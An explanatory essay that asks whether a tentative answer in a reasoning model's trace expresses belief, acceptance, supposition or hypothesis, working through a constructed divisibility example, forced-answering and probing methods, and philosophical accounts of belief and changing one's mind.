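# What a tentative answer in a reasoning trace expresses: belief, acceptance, supposition or hypothesis

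## What is a tentative answer, and what is a change of mind?

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from all the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to many pages. The model often writes an answer to the question partway through, then keeps writing and sometimes ends with a different answer.

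Readers tend to describe such a trace as they would a person's working, saying that the model thought the answer was one thing and then changed its mind. Whether that description fits depends on what the first answer expressed. Someone who writes down a number halfway through a calculation may believe it, but they may also be assuming it for the moment or testing whether it is right. Crossing it out is a change of mind in only some of these cases.

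### Where the answers in the middle come from

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more probable. In the plain version of the method, the reward depends only on the final answer. A false line in the middle does not lower the reward if the trace still reaches the right answer, and the reward is the same whether or not the model "meant" the line in any sense.

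The method favours any working that raises the odds of a correct ending. Checking a result or trying a second method can do that, and both make the trace longer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note a consistent correlation between the length of a model's response and its accuracy, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the extra length contributes to accuracy. Developers also often train a smaller model to imitate traces written by a larger one, a procedure called distillation, and the smaller model learns to write long traces too. Of the eight models in the study, four were trained by the first method and four by distillation. A distilled model that writes "so the answer is" may be reproducing a turn of phrase, which is one reason to be careful about reading much into it.

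A tentative answer is an answer to the question asked that appears in the trace before the final answer, whether or not the model later replaces it. Partial results do not count because they answer a different question. Kang and colleagues found that the first tentative answer comes early in the trace on easier mathematics problems and later on hard competition problems. The text after that first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model. Traces usually contain more than one tentative answer. A sample of 100 traces contained 426, counting each repeat of the same number separately.

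### A small problem

The following five-line trace is a constructed example; no model produced it. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 2 or 3.

1. There are 30 multiples of 2 from 1 to 60.
2. There are 20 multiples of 3.
3. 30 + 20 = 50. So the answer is 50.
4. But the 10 multiples of 6 are in both lists, so they have been counted twice.
5. 50 − 10 = 40.

The model then gives 40 as its final answer, which is correct. The 30 and the 20 are partial results. The 50 is a tentative answer, and so is the 40 in line 5, even though the model keeps it.

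Line 3 is the important one. Its second sentence could be worded differently without changing the sums, and different wordings suggest different attitudes to the number 50.

### Attitudes and what tells them apart

In philosophy, an attitude is a state directed at a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. If one pupil believes that the answer is 50, another doubts it and a third hopes it, they have different attitudes to the same proposition.

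So the proposition cannot distinguish believing from hoping. According to functionalism, a widely held view, a state counts as a belief because of its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The encyclopedia compares this to a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and may use magnetic tape or lasers, but is a hard drive because of what it does when connected to a computer.

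For belief, the role looks roughly like this. Thinking through "there are 30 of these and 20 of those" and "the total is the sum" typically produces the belief that the total is 50. Once there, the belief combines with what the person wants: a pupil who wants to hand in the right answer will intend to hand in 50, and will say "50" if someone asks and there is no reason to lie. The pupil will also lean on it elsewhere. Asked how many numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, a pupil who believes the first answer is 50 will subtract and say 10. (The true figure is 20.)

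A state's role also includes what ends it. Showing the pupil the double count should end the belief that the answer is 50, and the pupil would be making a mistake to keep believing it. The pupil can still wish the answer were 50 without making a mistake.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this role is essential to belief. Dispositionalists count only the effects, so for them, believing that the answer is 50 means being disposed to act, speak and reason as though it were. Representationalists hold that something inside the believer must also represent the answer as 50 and be available for use in the ways typical of belief. The disagreement affects which experiments one would want to run on a model.

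With functional role in hand, the candidate readings of line 3 are easy to state. Each goes with a wording that suits it.

- Belief, "So the answer is 50": the model takes it to be true that the answer is 50, in a way that answers to evidence and is not tied to this one task.
- Acceptance, "I'll work with 50 for now": the model treats 50 as a premise in this context, for reasons that may be practical, whether or not it believes it.
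- Supposition, "Suppose it is 50": the model takes 50 as given for the sake of argument, to see what follows, and then drops it.
- Hypothesis, "50 looks right, let me test it": the model favours 50 and directs its inquiry at it, without yet believing it.

The list may be incomplete, since the philosopher Julia Staffel distinguishes the attitudes people hold while still reasoning from those that end the reasoning, and some philosophers doubt that language models have attitudes at all. Which attitude a tentative answer expresses depends on its functional role, and the wording is only a clue to that role. People write "so the answer is 50" when they still intend to check it, and they write "suppose it's 50" when they are already sure.

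### Changing one's mind, and making it up

In the late 1970s, the philosophers Annette Baier and Daniel Dennett both held that a person's mind can change in many ways without the person changing it. Dennett's chapter "How to Change Your Mind", in *Brainstorms* (1978), began as a reply to a draft of Baier's paper and gives several examples. Nobody is born knowing that turtles cannot fly, but hardly anyone learns it by changing their mind. Forgetting is not changing one's mind either. For Dennett, Saul did not change his mind on the road to Damascus, because the change in his mind was not his own act. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, adds the example of a bump on the head, which may well alter what someone believes.

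These cases suggest four conditions. Someone changes their mind on a question when

1. they had a stance on the question,
2. they later have a stance incompatible with the first,
3. the earlier and the later stance belong to the same subject, and
4. they moved from one to the other for reasons, or by reconsidering.

The turtle case fails the first condition. Forgetting fails the second, because it removes a stance without replacing it. The bump on the head fails the fourth, and so does Saul's conversion if Dennett has described it correctly. Some writers use the phrase more loosely. Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, also counts forming a new opinion or suspending an old one. On that usage, almost every trace that reaches an answer contains a change of mind, so we can't use the phrase to distinguish the readings of line 3.

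The second condition is easy to meet in arithmetic, where 50 and 40 cannot both be the count, but the two stances must concern the same question. Suppose a trace reaches 40, then switches to reading "2 or 3" as "2 or 3 but not both", and ends with 30. Each number is the right answer to a different question, so any change of mind was about what the question meant.

The first condition is harder, because it is not obvious what it takes to have a stance. Dennett gives the example of buying a boat. A broker finds a boat that meets every requirement on the buyer's list, but the buyer still has to decide to take it. That act ends the deliberation and commits the buyer. A buyer who then has second thoughts has not changed their mind until they back out of the deal. Dennett thinks judgment works the same way. Making up one's mind is committing oneself to the truth of a sentence. Dennett calls the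 resulting state an opinion and keeps "belief" for the wordless states that guide behaviour directly and that animals also have, though most philosophers would count many of these opinions as beliefs. On this account, a person can become less confident in an opinion without changing their mind, because they may still hold it.

The philosopher Keith Frankish, in The Splintered Mind's *If you want my opinion* (2007), concludes that to form an opinion on a topic is to stop deliberating about it. Applied to the trace, this gives a quick argument that line 3 contains no stance at all. The model kept working, so it had not made up its mind, and 40 was the first answer it settled on. On this description, the only change between line 3 and line 5 was that the model settled a question that had been open.

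This argument is too quick, because continuing to write does not have to mean continuing to deliberate. People check sums they already believe, and Woodard, in *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, follows Jane Friedman in treating such double-checking as an ordinary part of looking after one's beliefs. Philosophers also disagree about whether making up one's mind has to happen at a particular time. Matthew Boyle, in *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason*, argues against the "Process Theory", on which people exercise control over their beliefs only on the particular occasions when they deliberate and conclude with an act of judging. If Boyle is right, it may be a mistake to search a trace for the line where the model made up its mind. Only a contrast survives from Frankish's point: the move to 40 may be a change of mind if 50 was a stance, but otherwise the model made up its mind for the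 first time at 40. The same five lines of text are compatible with either.

Under the fourth condition, the reasons need not be new evidence. Woodard imagines Tom, a history buff who believes for two weeks that Amelia Earhart died in a plane crash, goes over the same evidence again, and comes to think that she died in Japanese captivity. Tom has changed his mind, and sensibly. The trace is similar, since the overlap between the two lists was there from the start. Woodard contrasts this redeliberation with "jumping", in which someone flips from one view to another as if by the toss of a coin, with no conscious or unconscious reasoning behind it. This could happen in language models, because most of them choose their words partly at random. If a model writes 50 in one sentence and 40 in the next only because of random sampling, it has jumped. In the example, line 4 supplies a reason, but it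 may not have caused the 40. An experimenter could test this by altering line 4 and seeing whether the answer changes.

According to the abstract of Baier's *Mind and change of mind* (1979), a creature that can change its mind must be able to conform to standards and judge when they apply, and it must be sensitive to training and criticism, but it need not use language. Dennett disagrees about language, holding that animals have no opinions because opinions are commitments to sentences. A language model can produce sentences, but it would be hard to establish that it treats a fault as a fault, as Baier requires.

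There is a complication in the Baier–Dennett account that bears directly on the example. Dennett reports Baier as holding that "cut and dried" corrections, those with no taint of uncertainty, are not changes of mind. Few corrections are more cut and dried than subtracting ten numbers that one has counted twice. So even a person who firmly believed 50 and then noticed the overlap would, by this standard, have corrected a slip and no more. Yet Woodard quotes Baier describing changes of mind as second thoughts that correct "faults of judgment", which sounds like a fair description of line 4. And Byrd, in *Is Reflective Reasoning Supposed To Change Your Mind?*, illustrates the idea with a multiplication: someone gives 2040 for 121 × 17, hears "try again", and thinks it over. (The product is 2057.)

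The looser standard seems better for a practical reason. If arithmetic corrections never count, the move from 50 to 40 is not a change of mind, whatever line 3 expressed. The four conditions leave this restriction out, but anyone who wants it can add it as a fifth.

The third condition, that both answers come from the same subject, is rarely a problem with people. If one pupil says 50 and the next says 40, nobody has changed their mind. With models the condition needs checking, because two runs of one model on the same question are more like two pupils than like one pupil at two times, and an experimenter can paste into a trace a line that the model never wrote. The safest case is a single unbroken trace from a single model, but some of the most informative experiments have to break the trace.

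### Three ways to find an answer in mid-trace

The simplest method is to read the trace and write down the answers in it. Kang and colleagues had a second language model do this. They split each trace at its line breaks, and the second model marked every line that gave a value for the requested quantity. This requires understanding what the problem asks for, but not being able to solve it. The output is a list of (position, value) pairs, which for the example would be (3, 50) and (5, 40). People checked the 426 answers from the 100 sampled traces and judged 94% of the extractions correct.

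Extraction measures what the text states, so it cannot show what the model would have answered if someone had asked it at line 3. It also loses the differences between the four wordings, because a pair like (3, 50) records the number without the words around it. A researcher would have to go back to the sentences to find out whether models suppose more often than they assert.

Forced answering does ask. The experimenter cuts the trace at some point, makes the model answer at once, and records the result, the forced answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, set out how to build the prompt. To find the forced answer after line 3 of the example, one would join these pieces in order:

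1. the question,
2. a marker that opens the model's reasoning,
3. lines 1 to 3 of the trace,
4. a marker that closes the reasoning,
5. the words "Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{".

The last piece is half of a typesetting command that puts a box round the answer, and with the bracket left open the natural continuation is a number. In symbols, the prompt after sentence i is

X_i = P + open + C_i + close + S,

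where P is the question, C_i is the trace up to sentence i, and S is the closing phrase. Repeating this for every sentence gives a series of forced answers. It starts with X_0, which contains no reasoning and so shows what the model would have said straight off.

Along with each answer, Scalena and colleagues record the model's confidence (p_i), which is the probability it gives to its preferred answer at that point. They count the model as having a guess only when p_i is above a threshold halfway between its confidence with no trace (p_0) and its confidence with the whole trace (p_n). If those were 0.2 and 0.9, the threshold would be 0.55. They call a guess a "mid-guess" if it differs from the final answer and a "final-guess" if it matches. Their method doesn't cover problems that the model answers correctly without reasoning, because they leave out those traces.

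Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use nearly the same procedure but add a rule for smoothing out noise. A forced answer sometimes flips for a sentence or two and then flips back. In a longer trace, the series might run 50, 50, 50, 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 40, 40, 40. Datta and colleagues treat an isolated change like the first 40 as local instability, and their smoothing rule accepts a new answer only after it has held for a set number of sentences in a row. In Woodard's terms, this is only a rough filter against jumping, because an answer can last without a reason behind it.

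Forced answering measures a disposition to give a particular answer if the model had to stop at that point. A dispositionalist about belief should find this interesting, though it is only one of the many dispositions that make up a belief. The method's weakness is that the experimenter creates the situation. Frankish remarks that the need to give an opinion often forces people to create one, and the open bracket may do the same to a model that had not settled on an answer. The confidence threshold guards against this only in part. Cutting the reasoning short can also disturb the model. Boppana and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, suspect that small models handle the cut badly because it is so abrupt that they must continue from text unlike anything they would produce themselves.

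The third method uses a probe, which reads information from the model's activations without interrupting it. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, and they carry information that may not yet be in the words. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract some of that information. Researchers collect activations from many traces, label each with the fact of interest, and train the probe to predict the label. Then they run it on traces that were not used in training.

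What a probe measures depends on its labels. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on multiple-choice questions to predict which option the model would finally choose. If the example offered 30, 40, 50 and 60 as options, such a probe would output one of them at each point in the trace. Scalena and colleagues trained theirs to predict the trace's stage: no guess, mid-guess or final-guess. At line 3 this probe could output "mid-guess" but not "50". Scalena and colleagues' labels came from forced answers, so any distortion introduced by cutting the trace is also in the probe's training data.

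A representationalist would turn to probes first, since they are used to find something inside the model that carries the content. Suppose a probe picked out 40 from the activations at line 3, while the text still read 50. That would be good evidence that information about the later answer was already present. It would not show whether the rest of the model used that information, and on the functional account a state is a belief partly because of how it is used.

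## Is a tentative answer a belief?

If language models can have beliefs, a question discussed later, the obvious reading of line 3 is that the model wrote "So the answer is 50" because it believed that the answer was 50. On this reading, it stopped believing this when it noticed the double count.

### The marks of belief

A belief is mistaken if it is false. If the correct answer is 40, someone who believes it is 50 has made a mistake, but someone who assumes it is 50 to show that this leads to an absurdity has not.

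Beliefs also respond to evidence. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton notes that many philosophers consider this part of what a belief is, and distinguishes their claim from the weaker one that beliefs ought to respond to evidence. If a model found the double count but kept writing 50, its answer would be a bad belief under the weaker claim, but might never have been a belief under the stronger one.

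People can't believe things at will, either. A pupil who has seen the double count can write down 50 to win a prize, but the prize won't make the pupil believe the answer is 50. Anyone can, however, assume that it is 50 whenever they like.

Finally, a belief is available for speech and action outside the task that produced it. Speech and action can conflict, as Marley-Payne points out in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. For example, a model could state 50 and then calculate with 40. Marley-Payne rejects the view that what people say should settle what they believe in such cases, which is another reason to treat the wording of line 3 as only a clue.

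As far as the text can show, line 3 does well on truth, evidence and the will. The 50 comes from a sum, the word "so" presents it as a conclusion, and the model gives it up when it finds a fault. Availability outside the task is harder to judge because a trace usually concerns one question, so a tentative answer has little chance to affect anything else. An experimenter could test this by interrupting the model after line 3, asking how many of the numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and seeing whether it says 10, as the pupil does.

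### Believing and still checking

After reaching a tentative answer, the model keeps working on the same question, which is harder to reconcile with belief. Friedman (2019) argues in *Inquiry and Belief* that nobody can coherently believe an answer to a question while still inquiring into it.

The argument begins with Friedman's claim that every inquirer has an "interrogative attitude", which is Friedman's term for curiosity, wondering, deliberation and other ways of having a question open. An actor preparing for a role might shadow a detective all day, knocking on the same doors and making the same calls, but the actor isn't inquiring into the robbery because he has no open question about who did it.

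Friedman then imagines three versions of the fictional detective Inspector Morse, each investigating the murder of an Oxford doctor. One is trying to find the killer. Another is the killer and only pretends to investigate. The third is innocent, but an old enemy has planted false memories in his mind, so he is convinced that he did it and pretends too. It would be odd to say that this third Morse wonders who killed the doctor, even though he doesn't know who did. Believing an answer seems enough to close the question. Friedman draws from these cases the norm that one ought not to inquire into a question and believe a complete answer to it at the same time.

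A complete answer leaves no part of the question open. "There are 30 multiples of 2" is not a complete answer to the problem, so the model can believe lines 1 and 2 while it works. "50" is a complete answer, so a model that writes "So it is 50" and goes on checking is either incoherent or does not believe that the answer is 50. If we read the trace charitably, we should say that the model does not believe it.

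The norm also explains why "The answer is 50, but I wonder what the answer is" sounds so bad. Confidence doesn't clash with wondering in this way. Someone who knows that four fair coins have been tossed should be 93.75% confident that they did not all land heads, but can still sensibly wonder whether they did. Friedman concludes that even very high confidence does not settle a question. So if an experimenter cuts a trace short to force an answer and the model puts 94% on 50, that figure measures the model's confidence but, on this view, leaves open whether the model believes the answer is 50.

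The norm is weaker evidence against the belief reading than it seems. First, it concerns what an inquirer ought to do, so someone can still hold an incoherent combination of attitudes. Friedman mentions someone who believes that Joe is the murderer, momentarily forgets having this belief, and wonders who did it. Second, we usually assume that people are coherent unless something suggests otherwise, but it's not clear that we should assume the same of a language model.

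The norm also applies only to attitudes held at the same time. Friedman allows double-checking, but a fully rational double-checker first puts the belief on hold, typically by suspending judgment, and then reopens the question. A belief can settle a question even if it lasts only a moment, so the model could have believed 50 at line 3 and dropped the belief at line 4, when it wrote "But". To conclude that it never believed 50, we would have to know that the question was still open when it wrote line 3, and we can't learn that from the later lines.

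### Is it only knowledge that closes a question?

Several philosophers reject the norm. Sapir and van Elswyk, in *Hedging and the ignorance norm on inquiry*, hold that only knowledge rules out inquiry. In their example of a real failing, Nikolai knows that there is leftover milk in the fridge and wonders whether there is any. Hannah, in contrast, needs to get to the bank by Sunday and remembers that it was open on a Sunday some time ago. She is about to check its website when a friend asks whether it will be open. Hannah says that she believes so, but that a lot depends on it and she was going to double-check. She seems to be doing nothing wrong, and she still seems to believe that the bank will be open.

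In *Comments on Jane Friedman, “Inquiry and Belief”*, a response to an earlier version of the argument, Pautz (2015) describes a child who believes in God because adults told him God exists. The child keeps going to church and relying on the belief, but he also reads philosophers because he wants to know, or at least to be surer. Pautz sees nothing irrational in holding a belief while seeking knowledge or greater confidence.

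Friedman anticipates sentences like "I believe Alice left for the day, but let me check" and suggests that "I believe" is a hedge there. Some philosophers have argued that such sentences don't report beliefs. Sapir and van Elswyk agree that "I believe" is a hedge but think the speaker must still have the belief. "There is leftover milk, I believe, but I don't believe there is leftover milk" is a contradiction.

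The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Pautz's child acts on the belief throughout the inquiry, so a theory on which the child no longer believes it has to discount most of what beliefs do. Their argument works best for hedged answers like "I think it's 50, let me check". Line 3 has no hedge, and Sapir and van Elswyk accept that a flat assertion presents the speaker as knowing, so they would find "The answer is 50, but is it?" as defective as Friedman does. But the model can't know that the answer is 50, because it isn't, so by their standard checking it would be improper only if the model were justified in thinking that it knew.

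Philosophers also disagree about the aim of inquiry. Sapir and van Elswyk argue that if the aim is knowledge, it makes sense to continue until one has it. Beddor (2024), in *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, denies that knowledge is the aim and proposes that inquiry aims to maximize the epistemic value of our degrees of confidence. On that view, someone who already believes an answer would still have a reason to check it, since checking can improve a degree of confidence that falls short of certainty.

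The book chapter *Inquiry* keeps much of Friedman's picture but links belief to the start of an inquiry rather than the end. On its account, treating something as settled means, above all, being willing to start a new inquiry from it. The question about numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 is therefore a better test of belief than whether the model keeps checking.

### Belief as a best guess

A different reply to Friedman lowers the standard for belief. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argue that the everyday notion of belief is weak, so someone may be entitled to believe something without being entitled to assert it. People readily say "I believe it will rain, but I'm not sure". If belief requires no more than this, a model can believe that the answer is 50 and still have good reason to keep working.

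Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, goes further. Suppose a woman holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each. Someone asked who will win can reasonably say "I think she will", although she will probably lose. Holguín argues that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. There is a strong case that believing is the same thing, since "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is" makes little sense. Friedman also considers lotteries but reaches nearly the opposite verdict, that it sounds strange to say a ticket-holder flatly believes the ticket will lose, because the question is still open for them.

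Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, who are sympathetic to this view of belief, explain how people choose a guess. A specific guess is more informative but less likely to be true, and guessers trade one against the other. The value of a guess p is

P(p) × J^Q(p),

where P(p) is the probability that p is true, Q(p) is the share of the possible answers that p rules out, and J, which is at least 1, is how much the guesser values being specific. Suppose that after line 3 the model gives 45% to 50, 30% to 40, 15% to 30 and 10% to 60. (These numbers are invented.) The guesses then score as follows.

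| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Value if J = 1 | Value if J = 5 | Value if J = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.50 | **2.53** |
| 50 or 40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | **1.68** | 2.37 |
| 50, 40 or 30 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A guesser who places no value on being specific doesn't commit to any answer. At J = 5 the best guess is "50 or 40", and from about 7.7 upwards it is "50". So a model could write "So the answer is 50" as a good guess while giving 50 less than an even chance.

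This makes it much easier for line 3 to count as a belief, but a belief in this sense has few of the marks set out above. On Holguín's account, what a person thinks is often a choice. It is relative to a question, and it is not what people rely on in reasoning or are willing to assert outright. Holguín accepts that if thinking is believing, nearly every existing theory of belief is false. A defender of the belief reading who adopts this account can still call line 3 a belief, but "belief" then means something close to a hypothesis that the model favours.

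Not everyone accepts that belief is so weak. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, disputes the linguistic evidence, and *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* raises a difficulty about beliefs in "if" sentences. Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, separate what people think from what they are sure of and connect each to action differently. For a trace, that distinction may be more useful than the argument over which of the two is belief. The belief reading is interesting when it implies that the model relies on the 50, and a model can make a best guess without relying on it.

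### The interruption test

To apply this reading, we can compare a tentative answer with the forced answer taken right after it. If the model believes 50 at line 3, its forced answer should be 50, just as a pupil who believed 50 would give that answer if they had to hand in the sheet at that moment. If the model answered 40 or 60, that would be strong evidence that it did not believe what it had just written.

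Kang and colleagues ran something close to this test in October 2025 as a step in preparing training data, but their main study used uncut traces. They gave five mathematics benchmarks to eight models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and collected 3,427 traces from each model. They compared every tentative answer with the next one in the same trace and called the text between the two a reflection. A reflection can leave the answer unchanged, correct it, replace a correct answer with a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another.

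Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Corrections, from a wrong answer to the right one, mostly made up less than 2%.

These are shares of reflections, and the share of traces with a correction can be higher. In the example trace, the only reflection changes the answer from 50 to 40. If the model had then confirmed 40 nine times, only one reflection in ten would be corrective, but the trace would still contain a correction. The models' final answers were right 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than their first answers, so at least that share of traces began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one.

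We would expect this stability if tentative answers express beliefs, since people who check a sum they believe usually find that it was right. But we would also expect it if tentative answers express something weaker than belief and the first answers were mostly correct, because there would be little to correct. Wrong answers are better evidence, and Kang and colleagues looked at these separately in two smaller models that they had trained to write long traces. When one tentative answer was wrong, the next was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Training on more examples of successful correction did not raise the figure. The models rarely corrected wrong answers, but these results don't show whether they overlooked evidence against those answers or never came across any.

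These results also suggest another reply to Friedman's objection, which holds only if a model that keeps checking is really inquiring. A model may have learned in training to write "let me verify" and do so without treating the question as open, much as the actor knocks on doors. It could then believe throughout that the answer is 50 without being incoherent. The low rate of correction is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, since an accountant who adds up every column twice to check for mistakes will also rarely find one.

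At least some of the checking improves accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector flagged a first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The detector makes mistakes, so the lost checking may not account for the whole drop.

The result closest to the interruption test comes from the training data, which Kang and colleagues built from a separate set of traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They cut each trace at one of its first six tentative answers and added the marker that closes the reasoning. The model that had written the trace then gave its final answer in its own words. This method intervenes less than that of Scalena and colleagues, which also supplies the beginning of the answer. The final answer differed from the tentative one in less than 0.5% of cases.

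That apparently near-perfect pass comes from traces that Kang and colleagues had already filtered. They kept only traces that ended with the correct answer and stated it more than six times on the way, because they needed long traces that they could cut at several points. This filter removes most of the cases that are interesting for the question about line 3. It would have excluded the example trace, which states 40 only once before the end. The figure of 0.5% shows that models stand by correct answers that they go on to repeat, but it gives very little evidence about wrong answers that they go on to replace.

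Even if line 3 itself passed the interruption test, that would not prove it expressed a belief. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel describes Una, a logic student who has to say whether a formula is a tautology (true whatever its parts stand for). She works out a truth table and becomes 80% confident that it is. She starts a proof in case she made a mistake, but runs out of time and writes "tautology". Una passes the interruption test, but she was still trying to find out whether the formula was a tautology, and she answered because she had to write something.

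Dorst and Mandelkern make a similar point about guessing aloud. Someone who will be punched unless they name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar should name a number, even if they have very little idea what it is. A model that has to finish with a single number is in much the same position. In the invented example above, it would answer 50 at 45% confidence, and a model that believed the answer was 50 would give the same answer.

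A further worry with a language model is that the answer is already in the text. The words "So the answer is 50" make 50 a likely continuation whether or not the model has anything like a belief that the answer is 50. An experimenter could check this by replacing the line with "So the answer is 47" and cutting the trace there. If the model answered 47, passing the test would show little more than a tendency to repeat the last answer in the text.

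The test is therefore better at ruling out belief than at establishing it. Failing would count heavily against belief, but we would expect a model to pass whether it believed the answer or held one of several weaker attitudes toward it. To distinguish belief from those attitudes, we would need to see the model use the 50 somewhere the task doesn't require it.

### Going from 50 to 40

If line 3 expresses a belief, the move to 40 revises that belief and can meet all four conditions for a change of mind. The belief is the required earlier stance, which was the condition most in doubt. An unbroken trace meets the other three, provided that the model is a subject at all and that the overlap noted in line 4 produced the 40.

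This holds even if Friedman is right that the model had to suspend its belief before it could reopen the question. The model would then have believed the answer was 50, briefly suspended judgment, and come to believe it was 40. People often change their minds this way when they reconsider something.

If the belief is only a best guess, a changed answer may not be a change of mind, because the best guess depends on the question. If a model gives 50 a probability of 45%, its best single-number answer to "How many are there?" may be 50, but its best answer to "Are there 50?" is no. A model that gave both answers would seem to have reversed itself without changing its mind. In the example, the answer changes between line 3 and line 5 while the question stays the same. If the model believed the answer was 50 and gave that up because of the overlap, it changed its mind in the ordinary sense.

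## Is it something accepted for the purposes of the task?

People sometimes reason from a claim they don't believe. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter gives the example of a lawyer who believes, based on the evidence, that her client is guilty. In the courtroom she accepts that the client is innocent and reasons accordingly, though she wouldn't do so at brunch with friends.

A model that writes "I'll work with 50 for now" may similarly be using 50 to continue the task without much confidence that the answer is 50. Friedman's objection to the belief reading would also not apply, since one can coherently work with an answer while still inquiring whether it is right.

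### Cohen: a feeling and a policy

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes belief from acceptance. Cohen holds that a person believes something if they are disposed to feel that it is true when they consider the matter, whether or not they are willing to act or reason on it. They accept it if they have a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, and they can have this policy whether or not it feels true to them.

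Belief in this sense is involuntary, but people can choose which premises to adopt. Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, compares this to adopting a policy of exercising three times a week. Belief also comes in degrees, from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, while a proposition is either among one's premises or not. Dellsén gives the example of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who both argued for their paper's central thesis but explained in a footnote that the order of their names reflects how strongly each believes it.

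Cohen also holds that someone who accepts some premises and sees that a conclusion follows from them accepts the conclusion too. Belief doesn't work this way if it requires a fixed level of confidence. To apply some of Dellsén's figures to the example trace, suppose that belief requires confidence above 90%, and that someone is 94% confident in each of the counts in lines 1 and 2, independently. Their confidence that both counts are right is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88%, so they believe each count but not that both are right. After twenty such steps, their confidence that every step is right is down to 29%.

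A reasoner who used only conclusions they were 90% sure of would soon have to stop. Accepting each intermediate result lets them continue. Lines 1 and 2 look like acceptance, because the 30 and the 20 go into the sum with no record of how likely they are to be right. To reach the answer, the model also needs the premise that the answer is the sum of the two counts. Anyone who accepts all three premises and sees what follows has accepted that the answer is 50. Line 4 shows that the third premise is false, so they have to give it up.

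When the model subtracts 10 from 50 in line 5, it uses 50 as the combined length of the two lists. That length is correct, so the step doesn't rely on the claim that 50 is the answer. The trace therefore gives little evidence that the model accepted its tentative answer for the purposes of the task. A longer task would be more informative, for example one that went on to ask how many numbers are left over.

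### Bratman: practical reasons for a premise

Cohen's definition leaves open why anyone would use a premise they don't believe. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context that one would not accept in another. The essay, reprinted in *Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1999), opens by describing people as planners with limited resources who need to coordinate with others and with themselves.

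Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* lists the five kinds of pressure in Bratman's essay. People may need to simplify their reasoning, to guard against the more serious of two errors, to cooperate with others, or to honour a special relationship such as friendship. They may also need an assumption before they can plan at all. Bratman's example of this last pressure is a soldier who doubts he will survive the day and says so in a letter, but then plans the day's tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there.

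Bratman's example of guarding against an error is a construction project. The planner must decide now whether to do all the work at once or in two parts, but is not sure there is enough money to do it all at once. Each subcontractor can give only a range of possible costs. The planner takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range, and decides on that basis.

Suppose the carpenter expects to charge between 10,000 and 16,000, the plumber between 5,000 and 9,000, and the electrician between 4,000 and 7,000. The planner has 28,000. The highest figures add up to 32,000, so the planner splits the project. Someone then offers the planner a bet on the total cost, and the closer guess wins. Guessing 32,000 would be foolish, and a sensible guess would be near 25,500, the total of the midpoints. The planner uses a different premise about the total in each context, even though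 the evidence about costs is the same and so, presumably, are the planner's beliefs about them.

Bratman denies that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence, and this case supports him. Someone who supposes that costs will be high, to see what follows, can stop after working out the total, but the planner goes on to make a decision. Dellsén similarly says that assuming a proposition in order to refute it is not acceptance, because one can do that without any policy of relying on it. People who are pretending usually keep their real plans separate from the pretended ones, but the planner really does plan to split the project.

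Paglieri thinks that beliefs and goals can explain the case without acceptance. The planner believes that very high costs are unlikely but possible and would cause financial trouble, and wants to avoid it. Paglieri takes a similar view of Bas van Fraassen's use of "acceptance" in the philosophy of science, where accepting a theory means believing that it is right about everything observable and committing to work with it.

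Paglieri's explanation seems right about why the planner is cautious, but it leaves out how the planner reasons. A cautious person could weigh every possible total by its probability and consequences. This planner uses a simpler method, adding up one column of figures as though they were settled. A word for the status of those figures is useful, especially when the evidence is a written trace of somebody's working.

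Paglieri retains acceptance as a conditional disposition. On this account, someone who believes a claim is ready to act on it in any circumstances, while someone who accepts it is ready to act on it only under certain conditions. This definition suits experiments because an experimenter can change the conditions.

### Soter: a gate on belief

Cohen and Bratman disagree about whether people accept the things they already believe. Cohen counts any premise that someone uses as accepted, so a model could both believe and accept that the answer is 50. Bratman treats belief as the default background of reasoning and acceptance as a way of adjusting that background. Soter follows Bratman and asks what the adjustment involves psychologically.

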